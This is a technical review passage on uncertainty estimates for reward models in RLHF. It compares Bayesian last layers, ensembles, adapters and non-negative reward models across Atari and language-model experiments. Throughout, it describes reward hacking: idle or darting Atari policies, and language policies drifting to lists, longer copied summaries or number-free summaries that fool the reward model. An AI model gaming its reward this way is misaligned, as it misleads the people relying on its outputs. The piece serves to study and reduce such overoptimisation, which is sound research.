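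Calibration is also an average over the answers in the test, so a reward model can be well calibrated and still overrate a rare kind of answer. Suppose 1% of a policy's answers have a flaw that the reward model overrates. In a test set drawn from the same policy, the flaw affects few comparisons, so it barely changes the average. Now suppose the policy writes 64 answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. At least one of the 64 has the flaw 47% of the time, and if the reward model overrates it enough, the policy returns that answer.

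*RewardUQ* leaves out reinforcement learning to separate the quality of the uncertainty estimates from the effects of policy training. Its results can therefore help a developer choose a method for predicting ordinary votes, but they do not show which method remains reliable when a policy exploits the reward model's errors.

### What a last-layer posterior caught in Atari games

Brown and colleagues tested that question in five Atari games. They had 12 ranked demonstrations per game, which give only 66 pairwise comparisons.

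The four label-free tasks added to the features' training each preserve different information. To predict which action the player took between two screens, the features have to encode the player's own movement. To predict the next screen, they have to encode short-term changes elsewhere in the game, and to estimate the time between two screens, they have to encode long-term progress. Reconstructing the screen is meant to preserve everything else.

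They trained one policy on the posterior's mean reward and another on its most probable reward. For each way of training the features, the table gives the higher of the two policies' game scores.

| Game | Rankings only | Label-free tasks only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 4,276 | 180 | 5,870 |
| Breakout | 410 | 367 | 393 |
| Enduro | 479 | 0 | 488 |
| Seaquest | 675 | 683 | 735 |
| Space Invaders | 1,482 | 396 | 1,119 |

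Features learned from the label-free tasks alone failed completely in Enduro and almost completely in Beam Rider. General information about a game is evidently not enough if a linear layer cannot turn it into the right reward. Training on these tasks as well as the rankings helped most in Beam Rider and hurt in Space Invaders.

The idle policy that exposed the flaw in the learned reward in Beam Rider is a useful test in all five games because it scores zero in each. In Enduro and Space Invaders, the mean reward already ranked it below four partly trained policies, so the uncertainty wasn't needed to reject it. In the other three games, the mean ranked it above all four. The lower bound corrected this fully in Beam Rider and mostly in Breakout.

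It failed in Seaquest, where the table compares its lower bounds with those from an ensemble of five separately trained networks and from a network with dropout on its last layer. The trained policies' true scores ranged from about 340 to about 890.

| Method | Weakest trained policy | Best trained policy | Idle policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian last layer | 10.8 | 25.3 | 842.5 |
| Ensemble of networks | −320.9 | −837.3 | −28,209.7 |
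| Dropout on the last layer | 49.5 | 214.2 | 10,478.5 |

An idle game of Seaquest lasts almost 100,000 steps, while the best trained policy survives about 2,300. The mean learned reward per step was 0.025 for both, so the idle game had a much higher total reward, and the lower bound did not offset the reward from the extra steps. The ensemble rejected the idle policy, but it also ranked the best trained policy below the weakest. It seems to have penalised long games in general, so it may have rejected the idle policy because of the game's length rather than the lack of play.

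When Brown and colleagues added one ranked demonstration of idling and resampled the last-layer weights, the idle policy's mean return fell from 2,472 to −322. The features could therefore distinguish idling from play, so feature collapse does not explain the last layer's failure. The original posterior had given very little probability to the weights that became typical after the demonstration was added. Either its prior was too restrictive or the sampling had not explored enough of the possible weights.

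Another test shows overoptimisation directly. In Beam Rider, a policy trained on the learned reward had a higher lower bound (38.1) than one trained on the true score (19.5), with both limited to 2,000 steps. But its true score was only 649, compared with 2,135 for the other policy. The lower bound did correctly rule out a crude exploit, a third policy that survived by darting left and right and scored almost nothing.

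### The case for last-layer uncertainty in language models

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, argue that most of the uncertainty is in the last layer. A language model learns its features from large amounts of text, and they work well on many tasks. The final weights are learned only from the preference data, so they are the part most likely to fail on unfamiliar answers. The paper cites experiments in which retraining only a network's last layer on better data removed its reliance on misleading shortcuts. In other experiments, language models fine-tuned on noisy labels still classified well once researchers fitted a new last layer to correct labels.

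This evidence shows that good last-layer weights often exist for a given set of features. But finding them required the right labels, and a developer may lack the comparisons that separate a shortcut from what people want. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tune the whole language model on the preference data, so their features no longer come purely from general pretraining.

Their measure of uncertainty is

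U(x) = b √(φ(x)ᵀM⁻¹φ(x)), with M = λI + Σ φφᵀ

where the sum runs over every preferred and every rejected answer, and b sets the overall scale. A theorem supports the formula for infinitely wide networks. With high probability, the error in the learned reward is at most U(x) plus a constant.

In the proof, the true reward equals a linear function of the learned features plus a correction for error in the weights that produce them. The correction depends on the input x, but the proof replaces it with a constant upper bound. The paper then drops this bound when comparing answers, since it is the same for all of them. But the actual error could be tiny for familiar answers and large for an answer that the features misrepresent. U(x) would not reflect the difference, because every last-layer method omits this uncertainty about the features.

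The matrix M causes a separate problem, because it adds up the features of single answers while people only compare answers. Return to the sixteen pairs that differ in formality but not in length, and suppose every answer has a length of 1. The feature vectors in each pair are (1, 1) and (0, 1), so with λ = 1

M = [ 17 16 ; 16 33 ]

Inverting M gives a variance of 0.056 for the weight on length, before scaling by b². The correct posterior variance is 1, the same as before any votes, because no comparison varied length. Summing over answers makes the effect of length look well known just because every answer has a length.

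### Using the uncertainty to train a policy

Zhang and colleagues tested U(x) on dialogue and summaries of Reddit posts, using a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. The large model labelled comparisons, a smaller reward model learned from those labels, and a policy optimised the smaller model's reward. The gap between the two models' rewards shows how far the policy has exploited the smaller model's errors. As training went on, U(x) generally rose with the gap. Disagreement among three smaller reward models tracked the gap less well, particularly on summaries.

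The gap between the large and small reward models' scores and the distance from familiar answers both tend to grow during training, so almost any measure of distance would rise with the gap. A stronger test would compare answers from the same stage of training and check whether those with higher uncertainty have larger errors. The two reward models also came from the same family of language models, LLaMA. If their features omit the same things, the gap does not reflect those omissions.

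A simple way to use U(x) is to subtract it from the reward of each answer. The paper proposes a milder penalty that considers the policy's answers together. Let g be the average feature vector of the policy's answers minus that of a set of reference answers, such as those people preferred in the training data. An adversary may choose any last-layer weights w that satisfy (w − ŵ)ᵀM(w − ŵ) ≤ b². The worst choice is

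w = ŵ − b M⁻¹g/√(gᵀM⁻¹g)

which leaves the policy with an average advantage of

ŵᵀg − b√(gᵀM⁻¹g)

over the reference answers. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in g. If M is the identity, b = 1 and half the policy's answers have features (1, 0) while the other half have (−1, 0), the penalty on each answer is 1. With a reference average of zero, the adversary's penalty is zero. This avoids excessive caution, but a policy could also produce two kinds of strange answer and incur no penalty for either.

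The next experiment used human preferences instead of the large reward model. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, was run with no penalty for uncertainty. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and three people decided the cases where its judgements were inconsistent or it called a tie. Ties account for the remaining percentage in each comparison.

| Policy and opponent | Dialogue, won–lost | Summaries, won–lost |
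|---|---|---|
| Penalty on each answer, against PPO | 33.5–27.0% | 50–30% |
| Adversarial penalty, against PPO | 31.0–20.0% | 75–18% |
| Adversarial penalty, against PPO with reference answers | 35.5–25.0% | 55–39% |
| Adversarial penalty, against the same without reference answers | 36.5–30.5% | 74–17% |
| Adversarial penalty, against an ensemble of three smaller reward models | 43.0–30.5% | 77–20% |

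Much of the improvement on summaries came from the reference answers, since removing them reduced performance more than removing the uncertainty did. The fairest test of the uncertainty is therefore the comparison with PPO that also had reference answers, which the adversarial penalty beat by 10.5 percentage points on dialogue and 16 on summaries. With only 200 dialogues and 100 posts, either margin could be due to chance, though it is less likely that both are. The results suggest that last-layer uncertainty helps a policy, but they do not show that it catches errors caused by the features.

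### Errors that a shared pretrained network creates

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much those errors might matter. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five T5 language models that differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each model on preferences with five further seeds, giving 25 reward models per task at each size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. For summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

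They diverged once a policy selected answers. For each Reddit post, one reward model picked the summary it scored highest out of 64, and the other models scored that summary. In the table, the excess is the first model's score minus the average score from models with a different pretrained network. The final column gives the share of this excess that disappears when a model with the same pretrained network scores the summary.

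| Weights per model | Score from the model that chose | Same pretrained network | Different pretrained network | Share of excess removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 | 27% |
| 770 million | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 | 29% |
| 3 billion | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 | 47% |

Models that shared a pretrained network thus had more than half of the excess in common. In a dialogue task with 32 answers per prompt, they removed between 36% and 59% of it. The true excess may be larger, because even the models with different pretrained networks learned from the same preference data.

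Reward models fine-tuned with different seeds still shared many errors, even though fine-tuning can change every weight in the network. This poses a difficulty for last-layer uncertainty, because a last-layer posterior changes fewer weights and keeps one set of features. Eisenstein and colleagues raise this objection to methods like that of Zhang and colleagues, which account for uncertainty from having a limited number of preference pairs but not for uncertainty in the pretrained features. However, the experiment did not isolate the final layer's features or include a Bayesian last layer.

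It also limits what the favourable comparison with ensembles shows. The three smaller reward models that the adversarial penalty outperformed all started from one pretrained network, which made them the weaker kind of ensemble. Each also had less than half as many weights as the reward model they were compared with.

### When more optimisation makes answers worse

Eisenstein and colleagues then trained policies on single reward models and on ensembles of five. A coefficient controls how strongly training keeps a policy near its starting point, so lowering it allows stronger optimisation. They scored the resulting dialogue answers with a much larger reward model. The table covers reward models with 220 million weights and uses the average reward of each ensemble.

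| Coefficient | Single reward model | Ensemble, same pretrained network | Ensemble, different pretrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

The single model and the two ensembles are nearly equal under mild optimisation. Under the hardest optimisation, the single model's answers become much worse, and using an ensemble with one pretrained network does little to prevent this. The ensemble with different pretrained networks declines far less. With reward models of 3 billion weights, neither ensemble declined on this task even under harder optimisation, although the one with different pretrained networks still did slightly better.

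Most of the benefit came from averaging the rewards. Subtracting the ensemble's standard deviation as a pessimistic penalty usually made little difference and sometimes did harm. In the hardest case above, it lowered the score of the ensemble with different pretrained networks from 1.22 to 0.64. A penalty on disagreement cannot help where the members all make the same mistake, and it can steer the policy away from good answers that they score differently.

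Eisenstein and colleagues found several changes in policy outputs that every member of a reward model ensemble mistakenly scored as improvements. After the policy was trained with the dialogue ensemble, about half of its answers were lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When the reward measured factual consistency, summaries became short and left out numbers.

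Using different pretrained networks therefore captures only some of the uncertainty that a Bayesian last layer omits, because five networks trained on the same kind of text and the same comparisons can extrapolate in the same wrong way.

### Reaching below the last layer

Adapters offer a way to include some of the earlier weights with less computation. A low-rank adapter keeps a weight matrix W fixed and adds to it the product BA of two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 16, B and A together have 131,072 weights, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W. In 2024, Yang and co-workers applied the Laplace approximation to such adapters in a reward model.

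This posterior has the same algebra as the linearised whole-network posterior, but with the gradient g restricted to the adapter weights, so it can also separate answers that share their final features. It has the same weakness with unused paths, because when B and A are both near zero, it puts all its probability on this part of the network having no effect.

Ensembles of adapters have had mixed results. The eight adapters in *RewardUQ* beat the Bayesian last layer on generic features. Zhang and colleagues' adversarial method beat five rank-32 adapters with a penalty on each answer, by 65.5% to 19% on dialogue and 84% to 16% on summaries. The adversarial method also benefited from reference answers and a milder penalty, so these margins do not show that last-layer uncertainty is better than uncertainty from adapters.

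Another option is to change the features themselves. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, write the reward as

r(x) = θᵀΦ

where θ describes the answer, Φ holds one weight per factor, and neither can contain negative numbers. Both have probability distributions, and their priors favour values near zero. The aim is for each answer to use only a few factors, and for the model as a whole to drop factors such as length that merely accompany good answers. Duan and colleagues train the language model together with these distributions, and report less overoptimisation and better performance on unfamiliar data than with strong alternatives.

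The underlying language model remains a point estimate. It turns an answer into an ordinary feature vector, which sets the distribution of θ. Two answers with the same feature vector have the same distribution of θ, but the reward model draws θ independently for each. With one factor of weight 1 and θ exponentially distributed with mean 1, the difference between their rewards has a standard deviation of 1.41, whereas with an ordinary Bayesian last layer it would be zero.

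That spread does not solve feature collapse. The predicted preference is still 50%, and no number of votes can change it while the features stay merged. Duan and colleagues treat the spread in θ as noise in human judgement and only the spread in Φ as uncertainty in the model. Their equations give an answer that activates none of the factors a reward of zero, the lowest possible value, with no uncertainty. This could discourage a policy from producing strange answers, but it would do so by giving them a low reward, not by detecting that they are unfamiliar.

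Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, predict a distribution over the preference probability itself rather than over weights. The network outputs a mean and a concentration for each pair, and a higher concentration means more confidence. It also takes example comparisons as input, so users can adjust its predictions without retraining. More examples raised its accuracy on a benchmark of reward models from 60.5% to 70.8%.

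The model's confidence depends little on the coverage of the training data. Hong and colleagues prove that their training loss for any one pair is lowest at a concentration of 2 + N/λ, where N is the number of examples and λ here sets the strength of a penalty. With λ = 1, the ideal concentration is 3 for one example and 18 for sixteen, whether or not the pair resembles anything in the training data. The corresponding ideal preferences are 67% and 94%. The penalty stops the model from becoming completely certain, but training does not specifically teach it to be less confident about unfamiliar answers.

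### Looking for collapse in the features

These experiments measure feature collapse only through its possible effects, such as low accuracy, shared errors and exploited rewards. Zhang and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues, and *RewardUQ* do not report how far apart their reward models' features are for answers that people would rate differently. Brown and colleagues came closest by plotting the features of their Atari models during play and reconstructing the screen from them. In Enduro, some features rose when the player passed a car and others fell when a car passed the player, and both events affect the score. In Space Invaders, the reconstruction seemed to leave out the player's ship. They thought the features probably still contained information about the ship, because predicting the player's actions requires it.

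A developer could measure collapse in a language reward model with pairs of answers that differ in one known way, such as a correct calculation and a copy with one wrong digit. If the distance ‖Δφ‖ between their features is much smaller than for pairs the model already ranks well, the last layer needs far more votes to learn the distinction. A larger distance would not show that the last layer can learn it, since the features might encode the changed digit but not that it is wrong. The developer could then fit a new linear layer to some of the pairs and test it on others. If that layer cannot identify the correct answers even with plenty of labels, no distribution over the last layer's weights can do so either.

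This test works only for differences that the developer thinks to include. Brown and colleagues list good feature pretraining among the assumptions behind their lower bounds, and leave for future work how to detect when a relevant feature is missing.
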